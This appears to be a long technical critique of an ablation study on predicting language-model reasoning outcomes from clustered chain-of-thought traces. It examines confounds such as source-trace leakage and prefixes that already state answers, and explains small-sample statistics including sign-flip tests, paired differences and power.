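The entropy weights don't strictly need clusters. For each chunk in the prefix, a program could find every trace that contains a chunk with a similarity of at least 0.75 to it, and calculate the weight from the outcomes of those traces. Counting the weights as a benefit of clustering is still fair if "clusters are crucial" means only that this particular method can't run without them.

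### Why similarities give cautious predictions

Cosine similarities between steps of the same problem often fall in a narrow range, because the steps share a subject. Scores from cluster matches can differ much more, and some can be zero. In an invented example, the true share of correct answers is 0.90, and the best 20 traces include five good matches, all correct, and fifteen poor matches, five of them correct.

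| Type of score | Good matches | Poor matches | Weight on the good matches | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster scores | 4.0 each | 0.4 each | 77% | 0.85 |
| Raw similarities | 0.70 each | 0.60 each | 28% | 0.52 |
| Similarities minus 0.58 | 0.12 each | 0.02 each | 67% | 0.78 |
| Equal scores | 1 each | 1 each | 25% | 0.50 |

The raw similarities rank the traces correctly, but they are too close together for the ranking to have much effect. Subtracting a constant from them fixes most of this problem without clustering. If rescaled similarities did nearly as well as clustering on the real puzzles, we would conclude that the method needs enough contrast between scores, and that clustering is one way to get it.

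Nearly equal weights can only partly explain predictions between 30% and 50%. They move the prediction toward the unweighted share of correct answers among the 20 chosen traces, which is close to the middle only if the traces are a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. If 18 were correct, the prediction would still be about 90%. So the chosen traces must often have been a poor guide to the outcome as well. Subtracting a constant from the scores would help separate the two problems, because it changes the weights without changing which 20 traces score highest. If the predictions stayed between 30% and 50% after this change, the problem would be the selection.

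Some independent evidence suggests that raw similarity is a poor guide to which steps matter. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps of a trace that help to detect a wrong answer. They labeled steps from competition problems as informative, irrelevant or repetitive, and looked at how close each step was to its neighbors in embedding space. This identified some irrelevant steps but didn't separate repetitive steps from informative ones, because the two are so similar in meaning. Their embeddings came from inside the reasoning model, so the result may not apply exactly to the sentence embeddings of Tyagi and colleagues.

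### Variants that would separate the changes

Researchers could get from the full method to chunk similarity in smaller steps, changing one thing at a time.

| Method | What counts as a match | Alignment | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Same cluster | In order, with gaps | Entropy |
| ignore_entropy | Same cluster | In order, with gaps | Equal |
| Clusters by position | Same cluster | Position by position | Equal |
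| Chunk similarity | Cosine similarity | Position by position | Equal |

Tyagi and colleagues ran all of these except clusters by position. Comparing that method with chunk similarity would show what exact cluster matches add when everything else is equal. The parts may interact, though, so changing them in a different order could give differences of other sizes. Even without a new run, the errors of ignore_entropy and chunk similarity could be compared on the same puzzles. If they were close, the entropy weights could account for most of the gap.

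A more direct test would drop the clusters and keep nearly everything else. Two chunks would match if their similarity was at least 0.75, matching would allow gaps, and each chunk would get an entropy weight from its neighbors, as described above. If this predicted answers as well as the full method, prediction would need a clear rule for matches and some way to use the outcomes, but not clusters. The graph could still be worth building as a summary of the traces.

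Two artificial clusterings would test whether the meaning of the clusters matters. One shuffles the chunks among the clusters at random, keeping every cluster the same size, and recalculates the entropy weights. The other groups chunks only if their text is identical. Shuffled clusters should predict the answer poorly if the method relies on meaning. Identical-text clusters might still predict it well, since traces on a short puzzle repeat many phrases word for word, and in that case the embedding model would add little.

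Fang and colleagues used a random control of this kind. Their method removes uninformative steps before a detector checks for wrong answers, and the control kept a random selection of steps instead. All four detectors did worse with the random selection than with the complete trace. One detector's score fell from 80.4 to 74.6, on a scale where 50 is chance, while the method's own selection raised it to 86.4. The gain therefore depends on which steps remain, not just on shortening the trace.

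None of the three predictors without clusters uses the outcomes when it scores a trace. A predictor that did would be a fairer comparison. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues included a simple classifier trained on word frequencies with their nine test tasks for analyzing reasoning. For these puzzles, researchers could train one on prefixes of the 1,000 labeled traces. Without clusters or embeddings, it would learn which words go with correct answers, much as the entropy weights pick out informative clusters.

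### Replacing the embedding model

Swapping in another embedding model to test its contribution, while leaving the threshold at 0.75, would change more than the quality of the embeddings, because embedding models produce similarities in different ranges. Here are three pairs of chunks with invented similarities from two models.

| Pair of chunks | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "the product is even" / "2 divides the product" | 0.82 | 0.93 |
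| "the cut is vertical" / "the knife goes straight down" | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| "each piece has a hole" / "neither piece has a hole" | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Both models rank the pairs in the same order, but at a threshold of 0.75, model 1 merges two pairs and model 2 merges all three. Raising model 2's threshold to 0.85 would make the results identical. In general, the order in which the worst-pair rule merges clusters depends only on the ranking of the similarities, so two models that rank all pairs the same way produce the same sequence of merges. The threshold only determines where the sequence stops. Swapping models at a fixed threshold could therefore make the predictions better or worse even if both models ranked all pairs the same way.

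The extra merge changes the entropy weights. Suppose 10% of the traces that pass through "each piece has a hole" are correct, compared with 90% of those that pass through "neither piece has a hole". Each cluster then has a weight of 0.53. If the two clusters are equally large and no trace visits both, half the traces in the merged cluster are correct, so its weight is zero and the most informative step in the puzzle contributes nothing. Too high a threshold instead leaves many chunks alone in their clusters, each with the full weight of 1.

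A fair swap of embedding models would give each model its own threshold. The simplest way is to stop merging at the same number of clusters for both, and another is to tune each threshold on the AIME problem, as with any re-tuned variant. Plotting the error against the number of clusters for each model would be better still, because one model might do better with 200 clusters and the other with 600. The second pass has its own similarity threshold, which also needs to be set for each model, because a new embedding model would otherwise change how many pairs GPT-4o-mini judges.

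Removing the second pass would raise a similar problem. Tyagi and colleagues write that the first pass does most of the clustering, so they might reasonably expect a simpler method without GPT-4o-mini to do nearly as well. But skipping the second pass leaves more and smaller clusters, so a difference in results could come from the number of clusters rather than from GPT-4o-mini's judgment. The test should therefore include a version that uses only the first pass, with a threshold low enough to give the same number of clusters as both passes together.

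### How other studies checked their clusters

Thresholds vary between studies. *Retrieval-of-Thought* (2025), which reuses steps from earlier solutions to speed up reasoning, links two steps when their similarity reaches 0.85. That threshold isn't necessarily stricter than 0.75, because similarity scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable.

The number of clusters can be just as arbitrary. Yu and colleagues sorted steps into five states, while *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) borrowed their embedding and used seven. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) chose the number more systematically. It clustered descriptions of how larger models outperform smaller ones, trying several numbers of clusters and several levels of embedding compression. It then narrowed the options with quantitative measures and had a language model compare the remaining clusterings for coherence, separation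 and ease of interpretation. This is a good way to find clusters that people can understand, but they need not be the best clusters for prediction.

*AlgoTrace* (2025) tested the stability of its clusters by fixing their number at 50, building them from between 1 and 50 responses, and measuring how well the groupings agreed, with a correction for chance. The groupings were highly consistent when built from at least five responses. Tyagi and colleagues could run a similar test by building a graph from each half of their traces and comparing the clusters. Stable clusters can still be useless for prediction, but if the clusters changed a lot between halves, it would be hard to say what any one of them means.

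Clusters of reasoning text can turn out to be poorly separated. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) clustered 2,000 whole reasoning traces about logic problems, masking all numbers so that the traces wouldn't simply be grouped by problem. It measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares how close items are to their own cluster with how close they are to the nearest other cluster. The best clustering scored 0.088, whereas well-separated clusters usually score above 0.5. This didn't undermine the paper's main claim about the model's behavior, which was based on the model's choices and not on the text of its reasoning.

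Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared two algorithms for clustering sentences of reasoning by the model's internal activations. The model was gpt-oss-20b, which also produced most of the puzzle traces, and it was reasoning about moves in a small grid world. HDBSCAN found tighter groups but left 77.1% of the sentences out of any cluster, so the researchers used k-means, which assigns every sentence to one. The clusters had an agreement of only 0.131, on a scale from 0 to 1, with separate labels for what each sentence was doing, such as solving or concluding. The researchers therefore referred to the clusters by number and did not treat them as categories of meaning.

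Yu and colleagues checked their five states by reading the steps in each one and calculating the steps' average position in the trace. The position check is weaker than it looks because the embedding itself reflects how far the trace has progressed. Each step's embedding consists of the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that accumulates over all steps so far, and adding a step can never lower any of these values. Clusters built from this embedding would therefore tend to follow position even if they had nothing to do with the meaning of the steps.

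*Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Parupudi, 2025) comes closest to what the entropy weights do. Parupudi clustered the sentences from 1,000 solutions, each to a different school math problem, and calculated what share of each cluster's sentences came from correct solutions. Although 84.9% of the solutions were correct, none of the 11 sentences in a cluster about combinations with restrictions came from a correct one. The difference was statistically significant.

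But the test treats the sentences as independent, even though all sentences from one solution share the same label. If the 11 sentences came from a single problem about pizza toppings, the finding would reflect only one failure, which is unsurprising when about 15% of all solutions failed. The entropy weights avoid this mistake because they are based on counts of traces, not sentences, although rare clusters can still get high weights by luck. Parupudi reports no results with another embedding or clustering algorithm, so it is also unclear whether the weak spots depend on those choices.

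### The prefix's own trace

One published sample response shows how the test prefixes overlap with the traces behind the graph. Given all 1,000 traces of the bagel puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that one contained the exact text of the prefix and ended with the wrong answer, two holes. It still predicted a 77% chance of a correct answer.

The full method has no such restraint unless the code leaves the source trace out, and the published description doesn't settle this. Suppose the source trace gets a share w of the total weight, the other 19 traces predict m, and the true share is q. The source trace's answer is one random draw that is correct with probability q, so

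expected squared error = w² q(1 − q) + (1 − w)² (m − q)²

The first term is the noise from relying on a single trace, and the second is the error of the other 19 traces, reduced because they have less weight. The square roots for two hypothetical prefixes show when the overlap helps.

| Weight on the source trace | Settled prefix (q = 0.95, m = 0.70) | Open prefix (q = 0.50, m = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
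| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.05 | 0.238 | 0.239 |
| 0.20 | 0.205 | 0.224 |
| 0.50 | 0.166 | 0.280 |

A large weight on the source trace helps with settled prefixes and hurts with open ones. Compared with the predictors without clusters, the full method likewise has its clearest advantage on settled prefixes and does worse on open ones. Any method that makes confident predictions could produce this pattern, so it is only a hint that the weight explains the full method's results.

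Entropy weights can considerably increase the source trace's share of the total weight. Suppose a prefix has 15 nodes, five of which no other trace visits. Each of those five has a weight of 1, and the other ten have a combined weight of 2, so the source trace scores 7. If the other 19 traces each match eight nodes with a combined weight of 1.5, the source trace gets 20% of the total weight. With ignore_entropy, it scores 15 against 8 for each of the others, and its share drops to 9%. The benefit of the entropy weights could therefore come partly from finding the source trace.

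However, the overlap is unlikely to explain the effect of the sliding window. A prefix always starts at the first node of its source trace, so the source trace still matches perfectly in no_sliding, and the other traces can't score higher than they did with the window. The source trace's share of the weight therefore can't fall as long as the other 19 traces stay the same, yet no_sliding did much worse.

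The overlap also makes the comparison with chunk similarity less fair. Under chunk similarity, the source trace scores exactly 1, but it gets only 7.5% of the weight if the other 19 traces have similarities of about 0.65. Gemini with 20 traces would rarely have the source trace, which would be among the 20 for about 2% of prefixes if the researchers picked them at random.

To check this, researchers could rebuild the graph from the roughly 900 traces that supplied no prefix and recalculate the entropy weights from those traces alone. They would need no new continuations, because they could keep the same prefixes and measured shares. Okcu and colleagues took a similar precaution when they used the model's activations to predict how decided it was. They kept all data from each run through the grid world together, in either the training set or the test set.

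### Prefixes that already contain the answer

Because a prefix can be as long as the whole trace, some prefixes include the model's answer. If a trace first states an answer 60% of the way through, about 40% of the prefixes drawn from it will contain that answer. Provisional answers are one kind of chunk the method looks for, and a cluster of chunks like "so there are no holes" probably has a very one-sided split and a weight close to 1. The entropy weights might therefore work mainly by detecting answers. Tyagi and colleagues don't report how many prefixes contain an answer.

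The full method did much better than the predictors without clusters when the outcome was nearly settled, which is also when stated answers should be most common. If most of that advantage comes from detecting stated answers, the graph may capture little about how the reasoning leads to the answer. A much simpler program could find the last answer stated in the prefix and look up how often traces that state it turn out to be correct.

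The most useful check is to score the existing predictions separately for prefixes with and without a stated answer. This requires only labels, and the researchers already used GPT-4o-mini to label the nodes that state an answer in their graph of another puzzle. If the full method kept its advantage on prefixes without an answer, and ignore_entropy still did worse there, the benefit of the weights would not come only from detecting answers. Researchers could also give all answer clusters a weight of zero and measure how much the error rises.

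Okcu and colleagues made a check of this kind by forcing the model to choose a move at many points in its reasoning and recording the probability of the move it eventually made. That probability rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was the same when they kept only the 35,379 of 98,310 prefixes that came before the model first mentioned a possible move, so repeating an earlier statement can't explain it.

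However, half of the decisions mentioned a move within the first 30% of the reasoning, so the late prefixes without a move came from the minority where the model took longer to name one, and those decisions may be unusual. Likewise, late puzzle prefixes without an answer would come from traces in which the model was slow to commit to one. It would therefore be better to compare the methods on matched prefixes of similar length, or to cut every trace just before its first stated answer.

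Ivanova and colleagues built similar controls into the task of predicting whether a model is about to stop reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark the passages that state an answer, and ended every test prefix just before one. They also balanced the two classes for each problem and within each 500-token range of prefix length, since longer prefixes are more likely to be near the end of the reasoning. A method therefore could not succeed by measuring length or identifying easy problems.

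Length and position could matter for the puzzles too. Long traces contain more windows, so they have more chances of a high score. If the model writes more when it can't find a solution, long traces may also end in wrong answers more often. Length and position can affect even a predictor that doesn't use the text. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) predicts the quality of reasoning from a graph of how the steps depend on one another, without their wording, but each node records the step's position.

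Baselines that use only length or position show how large this influence can be. Okcu and colleagues used the model's activations to predict how decided it was, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the measured values. A length baseline reached 0.644, and a position baseline reached 0.371. The researchers also compared each turning point, the sentence at which the model settled on a move, with a control sentence from the same decision, matched for position. One cluster appeared at 14.0% of the turning points and 5.9% of the controls, so position could explain some of its frequency at turning points but not all of it.

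A length baseline for the puzzles would be very easy to add. For a prefix of L nodes, its prediction would be the share of correct answers among all traces with at least L nodes. This baseline ignores the prefix's content, so the full method should clearly beat it if the clusters capture anything about the reasoning.

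## How to read small differences on six problems

Suppose a variant's average error over the six puzzles is 0.02 higher than the full method's. The removed part may matter, or another six puzzles might have given a difference of zero or −0.02. To tell which, a reader needs to know how much the difference varies across puzzles, which the average doesn't show.

### Four sources of variation

If Tyagi and colleagues repeated their study from the beginning, they would get different continuations, prefixes, traces and puzzles. Each of these adds some variation to the results.

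The researchers measured each share from only 150 continuations per prefix, which gives a standard error of at most 0.041. This noise has little effect on the ablation because they compared every variant with the same measured shares. It would typically raise an RMSE of 0.25 to no more than about 0.253. If two methods' predictions typically differ by 0.1, the noise adds a random error of about 0.0016 to the difference between their RMSEs on a puzzle with 100 prefixes.

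The choice of about 100 prefixes per puzzle matters more. If the squared errors on a puzzle have a mean of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the RMSE is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.016. The difference between two methods has a smaller standard error than this if they do badly on the same prefixes.

A different sample of 1,000 traces would produce different clusters, entropy weights and sets of 20 best matches. Five of the six variants use the same graph as the full method, so some of the random variation in the graph affects the variant and the full method equally. With only one set of traces per puzzle, there is no way to tell how much random variation remains in the differences between them. Measuring it would require sampling a second set for at least one puzzle and running the ablation again.

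The last source of variation is the choice of puzzles. A sliding window helps if traces reach the same step at different points, but helps very little if they all begin the same way. The true effect of removing it therefore differs from puzzle to puzzle, and using more continuations or prefixes can't reduce this variation.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a similar distinction for tests of language models. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently from run to run, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning the same questions shows only prediction noise. For example, if two models get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and each repeats its own answers on every run, their scores will never change. But another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because the choice of questions gives each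 score a standard deviation of about 5.

When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so averaging several answers per question made much smaller differences detectable. The puzzle study already averages over 150 continuations per prefix and 100 prefixes per puzzle, so its data noise, the variation that comes from the puzzles, is probably larger than its prediction noise.

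### Why 600 prefixes count as six observations

The roughly 600 prefixes are good evidence about these six puzzles. But the claim that a sliding window is essential also covers untested puzzles, and for that claim the study has only six observations.

Let τ be the standard deviation of a variant's true effect between puzzles, and let σ describe the noise within a puzzle, so that m prefixes give an error of σ/√m in that puzzle's difference. With n puzzles, the standard error of the average difference is

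SE = √(τ²/n + σ²/(nm))

Adding more prefixes reduces only the second term. The table uses invented values of τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.20, with 1,000 traces for each puzzle and 150 continuations for each prefix.

| Puzzles × prefixes per puzzle | Model outputs needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 96,000 | 0.022 |
| 6 × 1,000 | 906,000 | 0.021 |
| 12 × 50 | 102,000 | 0.017 |
| 24 × 25 | 114,000 | 0.013 |

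Using ten times as many prefixes would barely improve the estimate. Doubling the number of puzzles and halving the prefixes per puzzle would reduce the standard error by a quarter for about the same compute, but would require writing six more puzzles.

Benchmarks with groups of related questions have the same problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to produce many variants of each grade-school math question. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10.

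The usual formula for this loss is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. In Qiu's data, ρ was about 0.74 for templates and 0.037 for software repositories in a coding benchmark. The ablation has 100 prefixes per puzzle. If its differences had a within-puzzle correlation of 0.74, the 600 prefixes would be as informative as about 8 independent ones. At 0.037, they would be as informative as about 129.

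Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for grouped data like this, because they account for results in the same group being related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when every question was treated as independent. Treating all 600 puzzle prefixes as independent could understate the uncertainty to a similar degree or more.

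### Paired differences

Some puzzles are harder to predict than others for every method. Subtracting the full method's error from the variant's error on the same puzzle removes this shared difficulty. The result, a paired difference, is positive when the variant does worse. Here are two invented sets of six paired differences.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle 1 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
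| Puzzle 2 | 0.022 | −0.03 |
| Puzzle 3 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| Puzzle 4 | 0.021 | −0.04 |
| Puzzle 5 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| Puzzle 6 | 0.020 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0014 | 0.058 |
| Standard error | 0.0006 | 0.024 |
| 95% interval | 0.0185 to 0.0215 | −0.04 to 0.08 |

Both averages are 0.020, but the removal did about the same small amount of harm on every puzzle in the first set, while in the second set it did harm on three puzzles and helped on the other three. In the second case, the average on new puzzles could plausibly be zero, or four times as large as observed. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the averages.

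Pairing can greatly reduce the standard error. If the full method's errors on the six puzzles were 0.10, 0.18, 0.25, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.35, analyzing the first set without pairing would give a standard error of about 0.05 instead of 0.0006. Differences in difficulty between the puzzles would then hide a consistent difference of 0.02.

Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, since it needs no new data. The reduction is larger when the two systems being compared tend to do badly on the same questions. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Pairing should usually reduce variance by more than this in an ablation, because a variant shares most of its parts with the full method.

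### The sign-flip test

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The sign-flip test calculates the p-value exactly for a small set of paired differences.

The test assumes that if there is no real effect, a difference of 0.05 on a puzzle was just as likely to be −0.05. Six puzzles then have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of plus and minus signs. The two-sided p-value is the share of these patterns whose average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

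In the first set, only two of the 64 sign patterns, all plus and all minus, give an average of at least 0.020 in absolute value, so p = 2/64 = 0.031. In the second set, 30 of the 64 patterns do, so p = 0.47.

With six puzzles, the p-value cannot be below 0.031, however large the differences are. If even the smallest of the six differences has the opposite sign from the rest, p is at least 4/64 = 0.0625. A variant's effect can therefore be significant at the 5% level only if the variant does worse on all six puzzles or better on all six.

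Testing several variants requires a stricter threshold. If none of the parts mattered, six independent tests at the 5% level would still give at least one false alarm 26% of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/6 = 0.0083.

| Problems | Sign patterns | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
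| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0020 |

With the sign-flip test, a difference can be significant at the corrected threshold only if there are eight or more problems. With six, even a variant that did far worse on every problem could not reach significance.

A joint version of the test is less strict. For each of the 64 patterns, the researcher flips the differences of all six variants on a puzzle together and records the largest absolute average among the variants. A variant's corrected p-value is the share of patterns in which this value is at least as large as the variant's observed absolute average. It can be as low as 0.031 even with all six variants included. But this version requires a stronger assumption, that all six differences on a puzzle could equally well have been reversed at once.

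### The t-test and its power

The paired t-test can give much smaller p-values because it makes a stronger assumption, that the differences are independent draws from a normal distribution. With six puzzles, the result is significant at the 5% level if the average difference is more than 2.57 standard errors from zero, which equals 1.05 standard deviations of the differences. With the Bonferroni correction, the average must be more than 1.72 standard deviations from zero.

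For the first set, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0000004, while the exact test gives 0.031. The t-test's value is so much smaller because the test assumes normality, which six values are too few to check. For the second set, the two tests give similar p-values, 0.43 and 0.47.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. The t-test on six puzzles, with no correction for multiple tests, has low power unless the effect is large compared with how much it varies between puzzles.

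| True average effect, in standard deviations of the differences | Power |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1.0 | 51% |
| 1.4 | 78% |

If the true average effect were 0.02 and the differences varied as much as in the second set, the effect would be 0.35 standard deviations. A test on six puzzles would miss it almost nine times out of ten. Any significant result would also overstate the effect's size, because with that much variation an average must be above 0.06, three times the true value, to be significant.

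The sign-flip test has similar limits. If removing a part hurts performance on 90% of all puzzles, the chance that it does so on all six chosen ones is only 53%.

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed, which for a paired comparison with negligible answer noise is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω²/δ²

Here ω is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two constants in the formula correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. Miller's example, with ω² = 1/9 and δ = 0.03, requires about 969 questions. For the second set of puzzles, with ω = 0.058 and δ = 0.02, the formula gives about 65 puzzles, more than ten times as many as Tyagi and colleagues had. This is still far fewer than the thousand questions Miller suggests for new benchmarks, because errors averaged over 100 prefixes vary much less than single answers.

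### When a difference is not significant

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that a part has no effect. The second set is not significant, but its interval reaches 0.08, which would be a substantial loss for a method with an error of 0.25. To support the claim that a part is unnecessary, researchers have to choose a difference small enough to ignore, such as 0.01, and show that the whole interval lies between −0.01 and 0.01, which is far from true of the second set.

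It is also wrong to conclude that one part matters more than another just because only its effect is significant. A third invented set of 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.03 has an average of 0.030 and a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.045, and it is significant by either test. The second set is not significant, although its average of 0.020 is only 0.010 lower.

Comparing the two removals requires subtracting one effect from the other on each puzzle. The differences are −0.08, 0.07, −0.03, 0.09, −0.04 and 0.05, with an average of 0.01 and a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.08. There is no good evidence that removing the third set does more harm than removing the second. The study's division into essential parts and secondary details requires this kind of evidence, because it implies that the effects in one group are larger than those in the other.

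### The six puzzles as a sample

These tests treat the puzzles as random draws from a larger population. Miller explicitly assumes an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Tyagi and colleagues wrote their puzzles by hand, so it is hard to say what population the puzzles represent.

| Puzzle | What it is about | Possible answers given in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| bagel | Holes in the pieces of a sliced bagel | None |
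| starfish | Points on two stars and a starfish that lost an arm | 16 or 17 |
| waffle | Fitting waffles into a box | 2 or 3 |
| well | Trips to rescue small animals from a well | 1 or 2 |
| remainder | Remainders when dividing a sum of cubes | None |
| chairland | Shoes for a chair after its owner and a stool no longer need theirs | 2 or 0 |

Most of the six problems are short trick questions. The results may well extend to similar puzzles, but there is less reason to expect them on long proofs or programming tasks. Those tasks would usually produce longer traces with more room for an extra step, so allowing gaps in a match could matter much more.

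The study uses gpt-oss-20b for five puzzles and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the sixth, the bagel puzzle. An unusual result on the bagel puzzle could come from either the puzzle or the model. With only one Claude case, the study can't show which, or whether the ablation results hold for Claude in general.

The full method's parts may suit the remainder puzzle unusually well because the researchers chose them using a very similar AIME problem. Both problems ask when the sum of the first n cubes leaves a particular remainder, after division by n + 5 in the AIME problem and by n + 1 in the puzzle. If removing a part worsened the result by 0.07 on this puzzle and by 0.01 on each of the other five problems, the average effect would be 0.02 with the puzzle included and 0.01 without it.

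Qiu found a similar overlap in an early version of the GSM-Symbolic analysis. The planning and checking data used different templates, but most of the planning templates were based on the same original question as a template in the checking data. Removing the overlap hardly changed the main result, though it lowered the estimated correlation for another measure from 0.42 to 0.28. An overlap may therefore have little effect, but the only way to find out is to repeat the analysis without it. For the ablation, the simplest check is to leave out the remainder puzzle, but the sign-flip test can't produce a p-value as low as 0.05 with only five puzzles.

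### What the study supports

Tyagi and colleagues may use "significantly" to mean only that the differences for no_sliding, ignore_entropy and unweighted look large in their plot, since they name no test and give no interval. None of the three differences could be significant on six puzzles under the sign-flip test with a Bonferroni correction. They could be significant under a corrected t-test if the effects were consistent enough across puzzles.

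The evidence supports the claim that each of these three changes made predictions worse on average for the six puzzles. Readers can reasonably expect the same on similar puzzles, especially if each change made predictions worse on all or nearly all of the six. But the published text doesn't support a precise estimate of how much worse, a ranking of the three changes, or the claim that the three parts are essential for other kinds of problems.

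The true effects of use_all_rollouts, strict_subsequence and use_sentences could be slightly harmful, zero or slightly beneficial, and the averages don't show which. Calling the three parts secondary details suggests that their effects are known to be small, which is a slightly stronger claim than the researchers' own warning about variation between puzzles supports. The effects may be small, but showing this requires narrow intervals as well as small averages.

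All six variants had a higher average error than the full method, but this is weaker evidence that every part helps than six separate experiments would give. All six comparisons use the same full method, so if it was lucky on these puzzles, every variant looks worse. If all seven methods were equally good and differed only by chance, the full method would come first with a probability of 1/7, whereas six separate experiments would all favor it with a probability of only 1/64. It would beat all three close variants with a probability of 1/4.

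For a new puzzle, it is still probably better to keep the sliding window, the entropy weights and the weighted average. For the other three parts, it is reasonable to choose whichever version is more convenient.

### Advice for small samples

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers disagree about how to analyze small evaluations. Miller recommends calculating standard errors using the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. A 95% interval is then the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For simple averages over many questions, Miller sees no need for bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

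In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to both methods when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated many evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The same problems appeared in paired comparisons and with groups of related questions.

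The disagreement is mostly about sample size. Miller's formulas use an approximation that assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept them for evaluations with thousands. They deliberately don't name a number above which the approximation becomes safe. For mid-sized evaluations, they argue that better methods take almost no extra work, so there is little reason to risk relying on the approximation.

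Six puzzles are far below any of these limits. An interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors around the average of six normally distributed differences contains the true average only about 89% of the time. The t-test corrects this by using 2.57 instead of 1.96. Bootstrap resampling of the six puzzles would give slightly lower coverage than the 1.96 interval, because it also underestimates the standard error by about 9%. Qiu found the same weakness when resampling whole templates. With 10 templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time.

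Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a stated prior belief about plausible values. Their ready-made versions mainly handle answers that are right or wrong, so they don't apply directly to differences in RMSE. A similar model for the ablation would need a prior for how much effects vary between puzzles. This could help with the first invented set, where the six differences are so similar that the t-interval is extremely narrow. A reasonable prior would widen it, since effects this consistent are unusual. But with only six puzzles the choice of prior would matter, so the researchers should report results for more than one prior.

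Qiu suggests taking the missing information about variation from earlier results. A pilot with 15 questions gave a predicted factor of 3.49 for the increase in standard deviation from concentrating the problems on 10 templates, and the measured factor was 3.52. Tyagi and colleagues could do something similar if other groups published ablations of related methods on many problems. They can't estimate variation between problems from their single development problem.

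In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), Janez Demšar treats each dataset as one observation, as this problem requires. He warns that the t-test is sensitive to outliers and to errors that aren't comparable between datasets. For two methods, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of averaging errors. In the second invented set, the largest difference would count the same whether it was 0.10 or 0.50. The test gives p = 0.44 for that set, and its smallest possible p-value with six puzzles is again 0.031.

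For more than two methods, Demšar recommends ranking them on each dataset and comparing their average ranks. With the full method and six variants on six puzzles, a variant's average rank would have to be about 3.3 places worse than the full method's to be significant after correction, and the largest possible gap is 6. This threshold relies on an approximation that is doubtful with so few puzzles. Ranks also discard the size of each difference, which someone deciding whether to keep a part needs to know. It would be sensible to report the paired differences and their intervals first, then use a rank test to check that one unusual puzzle isn't responsible for the result.

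### Two reports with clearer uncertainty

Three of the four researchers behind the ablation were more explicit about uncertainty in a later project, in which Ivanova and colleagues compared methods for analyzing chains of thought. They plotted each method's average over their seven main tasks with error bars, stated that the bars showed one standard error, and cautioned that there were "only 7 samples". They also showed every method's result on every task.

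This is good practice, but such bars are narrower than 95% intervals. With seven tasks and normally distributed results, a bar of one standard error on each side contains the true average about 64% of the time. A 95% interval would be 2.45 times as wide.

The same project reports that methods other than language-model monitors did better on 6 of 9 tasks. If both kinds of method were equally likely to win each task, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The count of wins is therefore weak evidence that the other methods are better. Their very large advantage on some tasks is stronger evidence.

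*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail about its ablations. The researchers trained a language model to revise forecasts for groups of related questions, using the original forecaster's reasoning. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The original forecasts scored 0.1517. Three training runs with different random seeds, which changed the starting point and the order of the examples, scored 0.1385, 0.1372 and 0.1369.

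The three results show that the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky training run, but not whether it would hold on other questions. To assess that, Yuan and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, resampling the differences between methods over 1,587 test questions. They did the same for their ablations.

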